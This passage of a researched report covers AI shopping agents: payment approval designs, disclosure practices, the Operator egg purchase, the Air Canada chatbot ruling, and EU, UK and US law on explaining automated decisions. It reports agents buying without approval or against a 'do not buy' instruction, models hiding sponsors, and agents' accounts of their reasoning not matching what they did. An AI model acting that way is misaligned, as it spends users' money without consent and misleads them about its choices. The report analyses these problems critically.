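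The web studies offer some evidence that design can reduce the effort of checking an agent's work. Zhou and colleagues found that scheduled pauses cut the time users spent on each confirmation by 38%, because they had only the latest steps to consider. The specification's list of assumptions showed readers where the agent had made a choice for them. In the food order, a picture of the cart would have been the easiest explanation to check.

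In each case the reader could check the explanation against something they could see or remember, such as whether a cart held three items or whether the delivery crew would have clear access. The financial explanations mostly gave reasons that people could not check. A novice who reads that a fund suits a cautious investor would need to know about funds to disagree. Whether readers could check the explanation probably accounts for the difference between the two groups of studies better than the subject matter does, since the flowchart also failed when it gave readers a plausible process but no particular fact to check.

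Showing users more information is therefore not necessarily better. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) list what an agent could show, including where it is clicking, its reasoning, its overall plan and its next step. They confirmed the list with 20 people who tried simulated shopping and booking tasks, but did not test which items help users catch mistakes. The experiments above suggest giving priority to what the agent assumed, what it couldn't find, and any action it is about to take that the user can't undo.

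Ticks and seals need more care, because they can raise confidence whether or not anyone has checked anything. In the explanation packet for the washing machine, a tick beside the price shows that ordinary software has confirmed it. Information based only on the agent's own account of its work should not get the same symbol. A warning label is no substitute for checking, since Salvi and colleagues found that labels barely reduced the effect of a persuasive chatbot.

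The same approach could work for investments if the explanation covered the client instead of the product. Most people can't judge a fund, but they can judge a statement such as "I have assumed that you won't need this money for ten years and could accept losing a third of it." If the chatbots in the investment study had shown participants their recorded profiles, some of the misunderstandings might have been caught before anyone ranked a share. The participants who had confused two financial terms would still have needed help, so the profile would have to give amounts and dates in plain words, not labels such as "value investor".

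## Products in use: what they disclose, and what happens when purchases go wrong

Before a user approves a purchase, the shopping agents on sale in late 2026 mostly show the goods, the price and the payment card. The experiments suggest users need more information than this. The best evidence of what the agents show comes from the companies' own help pages, which describe how a product is meant to behave, and products sometimes behave differently.

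### What ChatGPT shows before it pays

OpenAI calls its newest consumer agents dots. A dot has its own computer and keeps working on a goal between conversations, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. The user chooses what it may do alone, reviews its work and can pause it at any time. OpenAI launched dots in September 2026 for Pro subscribers. On 2 December it extended them to the cheaper Plus plan (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

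Dots pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa and launched in the US on 13 November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, and Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, describe the same steps:

1. The user adds a card once.
2. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card.
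3. The user approves with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check, which creates a record of what the agent may buy.
4. The payment network issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date.
5. The agent pays with the token, and the charge lands on the real card.

For the washing machine, the user would see the £429 model, the total and the card. That is good evidence of authorisation, but it leaves out the shop's badge, the £389 machine and the box promising clear access. The dot may explain its choice in the chat, but that explanation would be a self-report, with the usual weaknesses.

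Constantin writes that OpenAI is not taking a cut of purchases for now. This removes one motive for steering users towards particular sellers. If the policy changes, users will need to hear about it when they approve a purchase, since most models in the flight-booking experiment hid their sponsors when they weren't required to disclose them.

The approval step may not last either. OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. A user with a £450 limit on household appliances would then learn about the washing machine only after the agent had bought it, so the explanation would come too late to prevent a mistake.

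### What the user can look up afterwards

When ChatGPT's desktop app uses a website's tools, it lists its activity by site under "Sources", according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*. A user could see that the agent had visited one marketplace and no electrical retailers. The list is much less useful for understanding why the agent picked the third listing.

The app also asks for confirmation before it makes a purchase or shares personal information. When it fills in an insurance form, this lets the applicant stop a wrong answer from reaching the insurer, but only if the applicant notices the error.

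OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* advises users of the browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers, to check website addresses, screenshots and confirmation requests, and to stop the task if the agent uses incorrect information. The advice is sensible but demanding. Participants in the web experiments caught only about half of the wrong answers, even when judging them was their whole task.

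OpenAI documented an older product, ChatGPT agent, in more detail before withdrawing it in favour of ChatGPT Work. ChatGPT agent displayed the model's chain of thought and a trace of all its activity, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry. Screenshots and browsing history stayed in the conversation until the user deleted them. OpenAI's documentation, *ChatGPT agent*, explains how to delete them but not how to export them.

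The agent took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser. This protected passwords, but it also left the record without images of what the user typed. If an insurance form later turned out to contain a wrong answer, an auditor might have to infer who entered it from the absence of screenshots.

The other gap was in businesses' compliance logs, which included conversations with the agent but left out its individual actions, its requests to apps and its chain of thought. An employee watching the screen could therefore see more of what the agent did than a compliance officer could later find in the logs.

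### Buying at a set price, and buying in a chat

Amazon offers a simpler kind of delegation. In October 2026, KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* described a test of an Amazon tool that tracked a product's price and bought the product once the price had dropped far enough. The user has already picked the product, so the tool decides only when to buy. "The price fell below your limit" fully explains why it bought that day, and a saved record of the price is enough to check that explanation.

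Perplexity's users can buy within a conversation and pay with PayPal. PayPal's guide for shoppers describes one chat that covers research, comparisons, recommendations and checkout, while PayPal manages the payment and the connections to merchants in the background. This is convenient, but shoppers may never open the seller's own page, where they could most easily spot a wrong detail in the recommendation.

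| | ChatGPT Wallet | Amazon's price-watching tool | Perplexity with PayPal |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the user agrees | At each purchase | In advance, for a chosen product and price | At checkout in the chat |
| Where a reason would appear | In the dot's messages | In the price condition | In the comparison and recommendation |
| Financial interest in the sale | OpenAI takes no cut for now | Amazon runs the shop | PayPal handles the payment |

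*Based on descriptions by Constantin, KSL and PayPal; the middle row is an inference from how each product works.*

### Investing, and places agents can't enter

Robo-advisers such as Betterment and Wealthfront placed trades for clients long before language-model agents existed. The client answers questions about goals and risk and accepts a portfolio. The software then buys the investments and rebalances them without the client's approval for each trade. An individual trade is easy to explain, because it happens when the portfolio has drifted from its target or the client has deposited money. The choice of portfolio is the decision that needs explaining, and the client approves it at the start and may not think about it again for years.

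General-purpose agents have less freedom to invest. Constantin says Schwab and JPMorgan are blocking AI agents, and AARP says OpenAI trained ChatGPT's agent mode to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers. A consumer can still ask a chatbot what to buy and then place the order personally. The broker's records then show an ordinary customer trade, and the only evidence of the advice is in the chat.

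Blocking agents from sites or purchases also affects how they explain their shopping choices. United Airlines announced in November that it would stop agents from booking tickets, as Amazon already does with purchases. OpenAI also kept a list of sites that ChatGPT agent could not visit. If a traveller asks why the agent didn't choose a cheaper United flight, the answer may be that it couldn't book one. If so, an agent that calls its pick "the best option" without mentioning the block leaves out the main reason for its choice.

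Some refusals are accidental. Pogorelec notes that shops' fraud systems may flag legitimate purchases by agents and then decline or cancel them. If a washing machine never arrives, the cause may be a fraud filter that neither the user nor the agent could see. The seller's or payment company's record of the declined order would show whether this had happened, and the agent's explanation of why it chose the machine would be irrelevant.

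### How much developers publish

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documented 30 widely used agents. Researchers from Cambridge, MIT, Stanford and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem collected public information on them in six categories: legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation, and safety.

The researchers gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded, and only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments, according to the AI Agent Index website. They also used GPT-5.2 with web search to look for errors, and had people review each suggestion.

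The *2025 AI Agent Index* found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related fields (56%). Only four of the 30 agents had formal safety and evaluation documents of their own, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. A developer may publish a long report on the language model behind an agent, but that report can't show how the model behaves once it has a browser, a saved address and a way to pay. For online retail, Digital Commerce 360 (2026) highlights the lack of information on how agents interact with other companies' systems.

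Browser agents, the kind most likely to do someone's shopping, were among the most autonomous. The researchers rated them at levels 4 to 5 on a five-level scale, where the user directs everything at level 1 and only watches at level 5. They also found that users had limited opportunity to intervene partway through a task.

An empty field means the researchers found nothing public, so the developer may have done the safety work and kept it private. Either way, it makes little difference to a consumer. The figures are also going out of date quickly, because the Index describes agents from 2025 and at least one of them, ChatGPT agent, no longer exists. OpenAI also moved away from its first checkout feature, Instant Checkout, soon after launching it in autumn 2025, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

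None of the six categories specifically covers money from sellers. A future edition could add a field for whether the agent's maker earns commission and whether the agent tells the user. Developers already know these facts, unlike the answers to most questions about a model's reasoning.

### What consumers tell surveys, and what they do

Consumers mostly say they want AI to help them choose but would rather handle the payment themselves. A survey of 1,000 Australian online shoppers, published in June 2026 by PayPal Australia and the e-commerce software company Commerce, found that 63% were interested in trying an agentic shopping tool, but only 4% wanted AI assistance at the point of payment (Tarre, 2026, *Australians embrace AI shopping tools, not checkout*).

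The contrast is real, but the questions probably exaggerate it. Wanting help at one particular moment is much more specific than being interested in trying something, which involves no commitment. Many people may also find paying easy enough without AI. Both publishers sell services to online shops, so neither is neutral.

The often-repeated figure that 23% of US consumers trust generative AI to handle payments comes from a survey by Visa, according to KSL. Visa is building payment systems for agents with spending limits and approval controls, so it benefits if the public concludes that agents need such controls. The figure may still be accurate. *Consumers want AI to help them shop* (Sandle, 2026) describes European research that also found most people weren't ready to let an agent control their money.

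*AI shopping assistants growing in popularity, but consumer trust still lags* (Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen, 2026) reports that most people who use these assistants still verify the recommendations before buying, particularly for costly or health-related purchases. Questions about trust don't reveal what people want explained, but this habit may offer a better clue. Explanations seem most useful for costly or health-related products, and few people would likely read them for everyday items such as shampoo.

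Observed spending is also low, as Stripe's Black Friday figures showed. The reluctance found in the surveys is only one possible cause. Subscribers to Plus couldn't use Wallet until the week after Black Friday, and several large companies still blocked agents. Spending data also can't show how many people considered using an agent and decided against it, because they cover only purchases.

### A dozen eggs for $31

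The best-known unwanted purchase by an agent happened in February 2025. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, was trying Operator, OpenAI's first browser agent, when it spent $31 on a dozen eggs without his approval. AARP retells the story and reports OpenAI's assurance that its later agent mode asks permission before making a purchase.

The card charge showed that Operator had made a purchase, and the conversation showed what Fowler had asked for, so nobody needed to know Operator's reasoning to establish what had happened. The action log could have shown whether Operator skipped the confirmation or misread something as consent, but that would matter more to OpenAI, which had to fix the fault, than to Fowler.

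Wallet's design addresses this failure better than another instruction to ask first. The payment network issues the token only after the user passes the security check, so an agent that forgets to ask has no token to spend. But dots can also sign in to websites with saved passwords, as Ortiz reports, and many shops keep a customer's card on file. If a dot could order with that card, the purchase might bypass Wallet, and the user would again depend on the agent remembering to ask.

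We can't tell from Fowler's egg purchase alone how often agents' purchases go wrong. His story became famous because he writes for a national newspaper and the price was amusing. Someone who receives the wrong brand of washing powder will probably return it or keep it, and the mistake will never appear in a collection of incidents. Companies see far more of these errors than the public does, but have little reason to publish them.

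### Orders and forms that may have gone through

Well-documented public cases of an agent filling in a consumer's form wrongly are hard to find. Their scarcity is only weak evidence that agents fill in forms well, because such mistakes can stay hidden for years.

OpenAI has, however, documented a fault that could produce a wrong order or form. The known issues in the July 2026 version of its *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* included a final screenshot that could be blank even when the agent had completed the task. On iPhones, a task could also appear paused after the user had approved an action.

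A user who sees a blank screenshot may assume that the order failed and try again. This could result in two washing machines being delivered, or in two conflicting benefits claims or visa applications in the same person's name. An explanation of why the agent chose a product would not help a user who doesn't know whether they have bought it. OpenAI advised users to review the linked source or result before retrying, which is right, because the shop's order page or the agency's receipt is better evidence than the agent's screenshot.

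### Who pays for the wrong shirt

The clearest example of a payment dispute is a hypothetical one in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The shop's record shows an order from the user's account, the agent provider's shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's shows the charge. Even if all three records are accurate, it may be impossible to connect the charge to the instruction.

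The shop may have done nothing wrong. When a user links an agent to an account, the agent receives an access token, which the shop accepts as proof of permission. The user may have granted that permission weeks before. The shop fills the order because the token is valid, and it never receives the instruction "do not buy it", which only the agent provider has. With a signed mandate for this particular task, the shop could tell that the purchase was not authorized, but only if it checked the mandate before accepting the order.

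Banks lack this information too. Panelists at the November 2026 annual conference of The Clearing House, a US payments company owned by large banks, discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated to an AI agent, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

For now, the shopper may well bear the loss. Bank of America, Capital One, ING and other banks have warned that customers who authorise an AI to buy may have to pay for the purchase if it misunderstands them, KSL reports. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-check company Nametag, calls this "the new refund trap" and recommends more identity checks. These would help if a thief had used the agent, but not in the case of the shirt, where everyone agrees whose agent it was.

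According to Kiplinger, American Express is the only card provider that currently offers protection against incorrect purchases by AI. If so, two people whose agents make the same mistake could end up paying different amounts because they used different cards. Wallet users keep their card's protections for eligible disputes, and Constantin gives the example of a defective item. A shirt that has no defect but that the user didn't want is a harder case. The card may therefore be one of the most important details on Wallet's approval screen, though few users are likely to realize this.

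### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The fourth case led to a ruling. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even if they had already travelled. The airline's policy, on another page of the same website, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused him a refund.

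In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found that Air Canada had made a negligent misrepresentation through its chatbot. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held that the company was responsible for everything on its website, and that the customer, Moffatt, had no reason to trust one page more than another. It awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

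Moffatt had kept a screenshot that proved what the chatbot had written. The ruling didn't depend on why the chatbot got the policy wrong, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked.

The case is a useful precedent for companies that answer customers through AI, although this tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. It applies less directly to a shopper's own agent, because Air Canada's chatbot spoke for the seller. But a shopper's agent could easily end up dealing with a seller's chatbot. If the chatbot promised the agent Friday delivery, the user would need the same kind of proof that Moffatt had. With ChatGPT agent, the screenshot would have been in the conversation history, so a user who deleted the chat would also have deleted the evidence.

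## Legal texts and rulings: consumer protection, data protection and AI law

Moffatt got his money back without learning why the chatbot was wrong. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, whom the court papers call CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. She wanted to know why. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is now the main European ruling on what someone in her position can demand to know.

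### The right to "meaningful information"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights against a controller, the company or public body that decides why and how to use their personal data. Article 22 gives them the right not to be subject to a decision made by software alone if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

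A company may still make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person contest the outcome, give their point of view and ask for a human to step in. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require the company to provide the same information without being asked when it obtains the data.

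For years, lawyers argued over whether these provisions gave people a right to have an individual decision explained. The Court held that they do, reasoning that people can't usefully contest a decision if they don't understand what led to it.

### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her. The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good, even though she had been refused over a payment of €10 a month. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had broken the GDPR, but the city authority responsible for enforcing that decision thought CK had already received enough information.

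CK challenged the city authority's decision before a Vienna court, which asked an expert what a proper answer would contain. The expert said the company should provide the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also said it should provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer.

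The Court of Justice asked for a shorter explanation. Even if the system is complicated, the controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a form the person can understand, and make clear which data it used.

| What the company might offer | Is it enough? |
|---|---|
| A complex formula or algorithm on its own | No, because it isn't concise and intelligible |
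| A detailed description of every step | No, for the same reason |
| How far different data about the person would have changed the result | A national court could accept this for a credit profile |
| An account that doesn't fit the real result | No, the company must explain the difference |

The words "actually applied" come close to a legal requirement that explanations be faithful. A plausible story about equal weights isn't enough if the company reached the score in some other way. Under the second row of the table, a company also can't satisfy the right by sending someone an action log of forty clicks. The third row describes a counterfactual explanation, similar to those Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017.

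A credit agency can look up its own formula, but a company that runs a language model may not know what procedure the model applied, and the model's account of it may be wrong. The company's safest answer would probably be to rerun the decision with altered data and report how the result changed. The Court was not considering language models, but its insistence that complexity is no excuse could cause difficulties for companies that use them.

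### Who gets to see a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet argued that a trade secret excused it from telling CK any more. The Court held that if a company believes an answer would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much to disclose. The authority or court must weigh the interests case by case, so the Court also ruled out an Austrian law that normally denied access whenever a business secret was at stake.

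An auditor may therefore see much more than the person affected. A data protection authority can demand all the information it needs for its work, and its staff owe a duty of secrecy. It could examine the whole scoring rule while CK received a few sentences about it. The same arrangement makes sense for AI agents, because a user can do little with a full technical record.

The ruling leaves CK few ways to test the explanation herself. She has a right to see her own data and correct any mistakes, but the Court did not adopt the expert's list, which included the comparison scores. If she suspects that the company's account is false, she will probably need the authority or a court to check it.

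### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes heavier duties on riskier AI systems. A law amending it, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed most of the duties that would help someone who wants a decision explained.

Article 50 mostly concerns whether people know they are dealing with AI. Providers, the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market under their own name, must make this clear to anyone who interacts with the system, unless it is obvious. The Omnibus did not defer that duty (*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator). Providers must also put a machine-readable mark on text, images, audio and video that their systems generate. Systems on the market before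 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule, while newer ones had to comply from August (Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026)).

Neither duty requires reasons. A mark on a shopping agent's closing summary would show that AI wrote it, which the user already knew.

Article 86 of the AI Act is closer to what a consumer might want, because it lets people ask a business to explain what role AI played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It applies when the business based the decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even if an employee made the final decision.

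The Act lists the high-risk uses in Annex III. Those most relevant to consumers are assessing creditworthiness, assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance, and deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. The list doesn't include choosing a washing machine, recommending an investment fund or pricing home insurance. An agent that fills in a life insurance application probably falls outside the list too, because the insurer's software assesses the risk.

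High-risk systems must record events automatically while they run. Both the provider and the business using the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months. That would often be long enough for a refused loan, which the applicant hears about at once, but it is far too short for a wrong answer on a life insurance form, which may come to light only when the family makes a claim.

The duties for systems on the AI Act's Annex III list, which includes credit scoring, now do not start until 2 December 2027, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the logging duties and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk.

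Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it may formally apply already. But it protects only people affected by high-risk systems, and it probably has little effect until the rules for classifying systems as high-risk apply. Someone who is refused a loan by a bank's software this December should rely on the GDPR.

### What the UK asks of businesses

The UK has no general AI statute, so ordinary consumer and data protection law applies to businesses that use agents. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) states that businesses are as responsible for an agent's conduct as for an employee's, even if another company built the agent. They must give customers the information they need for an informed decision, and an agent can also mislead by leaving information out. A business that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may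 have to compensate its customers. The law firm Lewis Silkin expects the CMA to use these powers against businesses that ignore the guidance (*Agentic AI and consumer law*, 2026).

One of the CMA's examples, a deal comparison service, comes close to a shopping agent. The service uses an agent to ask customers what they want and recommend the cheapest match. It should clearly disclose how much of the market the agent looked at, what data it searched, any limits on the results, how it ranks them, and any links with suppliers.

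For the washing machine, that might read, "I searched only one marketplace. I kept the results in the shop's own order. The marketplace pays us a commission." A company can write all three sentences without knowing how the model reasoned, and each would help the user judge the recommendation. The user still wouldn't learn that the badge swayed the agent, because the company may not know that either.

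The CMA's research paper from the same month, *Agentic AI and consumers*, suggests further safeguards for its imagined shopping and finance agent. They include:

- disclosure of the agent's limitations, incentives and affiliations;
- mandatory confirmation before high-risk actions;
- strong audit logs;
- clear liability if the agent acts outside the customer's instructions.

The CMA calls these safeguards illustrative, so they are weaker than legal duties. A company that kept no log of the £429 purchase would not break consumer law for that reason alone, but it might struggle to defend itself if the CMA investigated.

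The UK also loosened its rules on automated decisions on 5 February 2026, when it replaced its version of Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, according to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*. The old article nearly banned significant decisions made by software alone, but the new ones generally allow them if the company tells people about the decision, lets them respond and contest it, and gives them access to a human. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Because the law now allows more of these decisions, people depend more on the information they receive afterwards.

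These rules apply to a decision unless a human was meaningfully involved in it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), consulted on new guidance in the spring and is preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The Austrian ruling doesn't bind UK courts, though they may take it into account.

### Four regulators and one shopping assistant

The UK's CMA, FCA, ICO and communications regulator, Ofcom, work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). In March 2026 the DRCF published *The Future of Agentic AI*, a foresight paper that explores possible developments. It does not set policy, but it shows how the regulators are thinking.

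According to Digital Watch, the paper considers an AI assistant at a large retailer. The ICO would have an interest if the assistant decided who got credit or loyalty discounts, and the FCA if it recommended financial products. Ofcom might become involved if it searched other companies' websites, and the CMA if it steered customers away from competitors. Because each regulator would see only part of the assistant's conduct, a complete record would matter more than usual.

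The paper treats observability as a basic requirement, meaning that the business can work out what is happening inside a system from its outputs, including logs of its interactions, actions and reasoning steps. Logging reasoning steps and actions together is reasonable as long as readers remember that the model wrote the reasoning. The regulators also reject the excuse "my agent did it".

The paper describes "action bundling", in which an agent rushes through several steps that a person would have treated as separate decisions. The declaration that the delivery crew would have clear access is an example, because the agent makes it as part of the purchase. But the paper also warns that users may start approving requests without thinking if the agent stops to ask about every step. Mandatory confirmation therefore works best when limited to a few important actions, as the experiments on overreliance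 also suggest.

The regulators became more direct in the autumn. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), published on 30 October, sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents. In a joint letter on 16 November, the regulators told ministers what they expect of firms launching such agents (DRCF, 2026). *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the letter's complaint that firms' engagement with the regulators "has not been consistently early or open".

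### Australia, California and Colorado

Australian consumer law prohibits misleading conduct, whether or not the business intended to mislead. The Federal Court applied this rule to Trivago, a hotel comparison site that had advertised itself as a way to find the best price. The court found in 2020 that Trivago's ranking algorithm gave great weight to how much booking sites paid it per click, and in 2022 it ordered the company to pay A$44.7 million. In effect, the court used a law that does not mention algorithms to punish Trivago for giving customers a plausible but unfaithful explanation of its recommendations.

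In November 2026 Australia was consulting on changes to its competition and consumer laws to suit the growing use of AI, according to the Singapore newspaper Tamil Murasu (2026).

California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when software replaces, or largely replaces, human judgement in a significant decision about a consumer, meaning one about financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. Ordinary shopping doesn't count. The business must give notice beforehand, usually let the consumer opt out, and explain on request how the software used the consumer's information and what the outcome was. It can leave trade secrets out of the explanation.

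Colorado went further in 2024 with a law covering high-risk AI. A business that used such a system in refusing someone a loan or insurance, for example, would have to state its main reasons, say how far the AI contributed, and let the person correct wrong data and appeal. The legislature postponed the start date to 30 June 2026 and then resumed rewriting the law, so the 2024 text may not reflect what consumers in Colorado can demand now.

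### When the agent belongs to the user

Most rights to an explanation assume that a business decides something about a person, as in CK's case, where a company she had not chosen scored her. The washing-machine buyer is in a different position because he or she chose the agent, told it what to do and wanted it to succeed.

A buyer in the EU who asks the agent's maker for the logic behind the purchase can rely on Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR only if there is a controller. A company that runs the agent on its computers and determines how the buyer's request and address are used is probably a controller. If the buyer runs an open-weight model on a laptop at home, the GDPR's exemption for purely personal activities may apply, and there may be nobody who has to answer.

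The software must also have made the decision alone. A buyer who approves the basket before payment, as ChatGPT Wallet requires, has arguably made the decision personally. Oddly, this means someone who taps "approve" after three seconds may have a weaker right to an explanation than someone whose agent paid without asking. According to Digital Watch, the UK regulators don't count nominal oversight by someone with no real ability to intervene as human involvement. But a shopper who could have refused the purchase did have that ability, even if they barely used it.

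It is harder to settle whether buying a washing machine is significant enough. The purchase leaves the buyer owing money under a contract, which is a legal effect in the ordinary sense of the words. A court might hesitate to adopt this literal reading because it would also cover buying a dozen eggs. It might also object that the GDPR's examples are refusals of credit and jobs, and that this buyer asked for the contract. The literal reading is stronger than that objection suggests, because under the GDPR even someone who explicitly consents to an automated decision keeps the right to contest it and to learn its logic.

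Even a buyer who won on every point might not learn about the "Overall Pick" badge. The Court of Justice defined the right as one to an explanation of how the controller used the person's data. The buyer's budget, address and Friday deadline are personal data, but the badge is a fact about a listing. A company could accurately describe how the agent applied the budget and deadline without revealing what decided between the £429 machine and the £389 one. CK's case didn't raise this problem because it concerned how the company had used facts about her.

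The GDPR's general right of access may be more useful, since it applies even without an automated decision. Anyone can ask a controller for a copy of their personal data. For a shopping agent, that probably includes the user's request, the answers the agent entered in forms, and at least the parts of the action log that relate to the user. The user would learn more about the agent's actions than about the reasons for them.

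The AI Act offers less. It leaves shopping off the high-risk list, and the explanation under Article 86 is owed by the deployer, a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Shoppers who use an agent for themselves therefore probably have no deployer to ask for an explanation.

| Rule | Who owes what to whom | Does it reach the £429 purchase? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The controller explains to the person how it used their data in an automated decision | Arguably, if the agent bought alone; probably not if the user approved |
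| GDPR, general right of access | The controller gives the person a copy of their data | Yes, if a company runs the agent and controls the data |
| AI Act, Article 50 | The provider makes clear to people that they are dealing with AI | Yes, but it tells the user nothing new |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A business using a high-risk system explains its decision to the person affected | No |
| UK consumer law | The business gives customers the facts they need to decide | Yes, if a business supplies the agent |
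| California's rules from 2027 | The business explains a significant decision to the consumer | No |

When an agent fills in a form, the consumer's rights to an explanation can apply to a company that doesn't know why the agent answered as it did. Suppose an agent wrongly enters "none" under earlier claims, and the insurer's software uses that answer to set a price. The insurer is making a decision about a person, much as Dun & Bradstreet did. If the applicant asks which data it used, the reply should reveal the false answer, perhaps years before a claim would have. But the insurer can't explain why the agent wrote "none". Only the agent's maker might have a record of the reason, and its duty to explain is much less certain.

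### The shop's agent and the independent agent

The buyer could have used the marketplace's own assistant or one from a developer that runs no shop. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 paper by law professor Christoph Busch for the Brussels think tank, warns that an agent run by a merchant may have an inherent incentive to favour the merchant's own products. The consumer may not be able to see that the agent is favouring them.

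Having no stock to clear doesn't make an independent developer neutral, because some shops may pay it commission and others may block its agent. Its most useful disclosures are which shops the agent could reach and who pays the developer. A marketplace's most useful disclosures are that its agent searched only that marketplace and how products qualify for the "Overall Pick" badge.

The shop's agent is easier to deal with legally. One company runs the agent, displays the listings and takes the order, so it can't blame anyone else for a false delivery date. Air Canada tried to deny responsibility for what its own chatbot said and failed. The shop also holds all the records, including how it awards the badge. The buyer has more reason to distrust this agent's explanation, but an auditor could check it more easily.

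With an independent agent, the developer and the shop each hold part of the evidence, as with the unwanted shirt, and may not be willing to share it. UK consumer law would probably still cover the developer, since the CMA's deal comparison service also recommends other companies' products. A developer who hid a commission would be taking a considerable risk. But the shop isn't responsible for the developer's advice, and the developer isn't responsible for a false claim on the shop's page unless the developer should have caught it. A buyer who doesn't know which was at fault may have to pursue both.

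For both kinds of agent, EU law requires the shop to get the consumer's explicit acknowledgement that an order brings an obligation to pay. CERRE considers it unresolved whether an agent can give that acknowledgement on the consumer's behalf. Until this is settled, a signed mandate may prove what the consumer authorised without proving that the shop met its own duty.

### Whether new duties are needed

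Busch argues that EU consumer law assumes a human is making the purchase, often by looking at a screen. Lawmakers designed its disclosure rules around how much a person can read, a limit that agents don't share. A shop could send an agent a thousand lines of data about a washing machine, and the agent might pass on only three of them to the user. The law also protects consumers from dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, but it doesn't protect the agents acting for them. This is a weakness because badges and sales slogans sway many agents in experiments.

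CERRE's paper recommends that the EU clarify whether contracts made through agents are valid and how consumer law applies to them. It also recommends that companies build disclosure, consent and redress into the technical protocols that agents use, which it says would make compliance largely self-enforcing. For example, a shop's listing could include a standard field for paid placement, which the agent would have to show to the user.

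"Self-enforcing" seems optimistic. Software can reject a listing that leaves the field blank, but it can't detect that a shop has entered "none" despite paying a commission. Protocols would still make it much easier to compare what companies declare with what auditors find.

The strongest argument for acting soon is that the EU passed its main laws on online platforms after a few companies already dominated the market, when changing their conduct had become difficult and expensive. Busch accepts that early rules for agents might fit the technology badly, but thinks waiting is now the greater risk. He proposes putting new rules in the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law. They should be lighter for an agent that asks for confirmation at every step than for one that buys on its own.

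The CMA, by contrast, argues that "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation" could hold back innovation, and that existing principles of fairness already apply to AI. Similarly, Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, quotes the ICO's director of technology regulation as saying that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Trivago's case supports this view, because the court punished the company under existing law for misdescribing its ranking.

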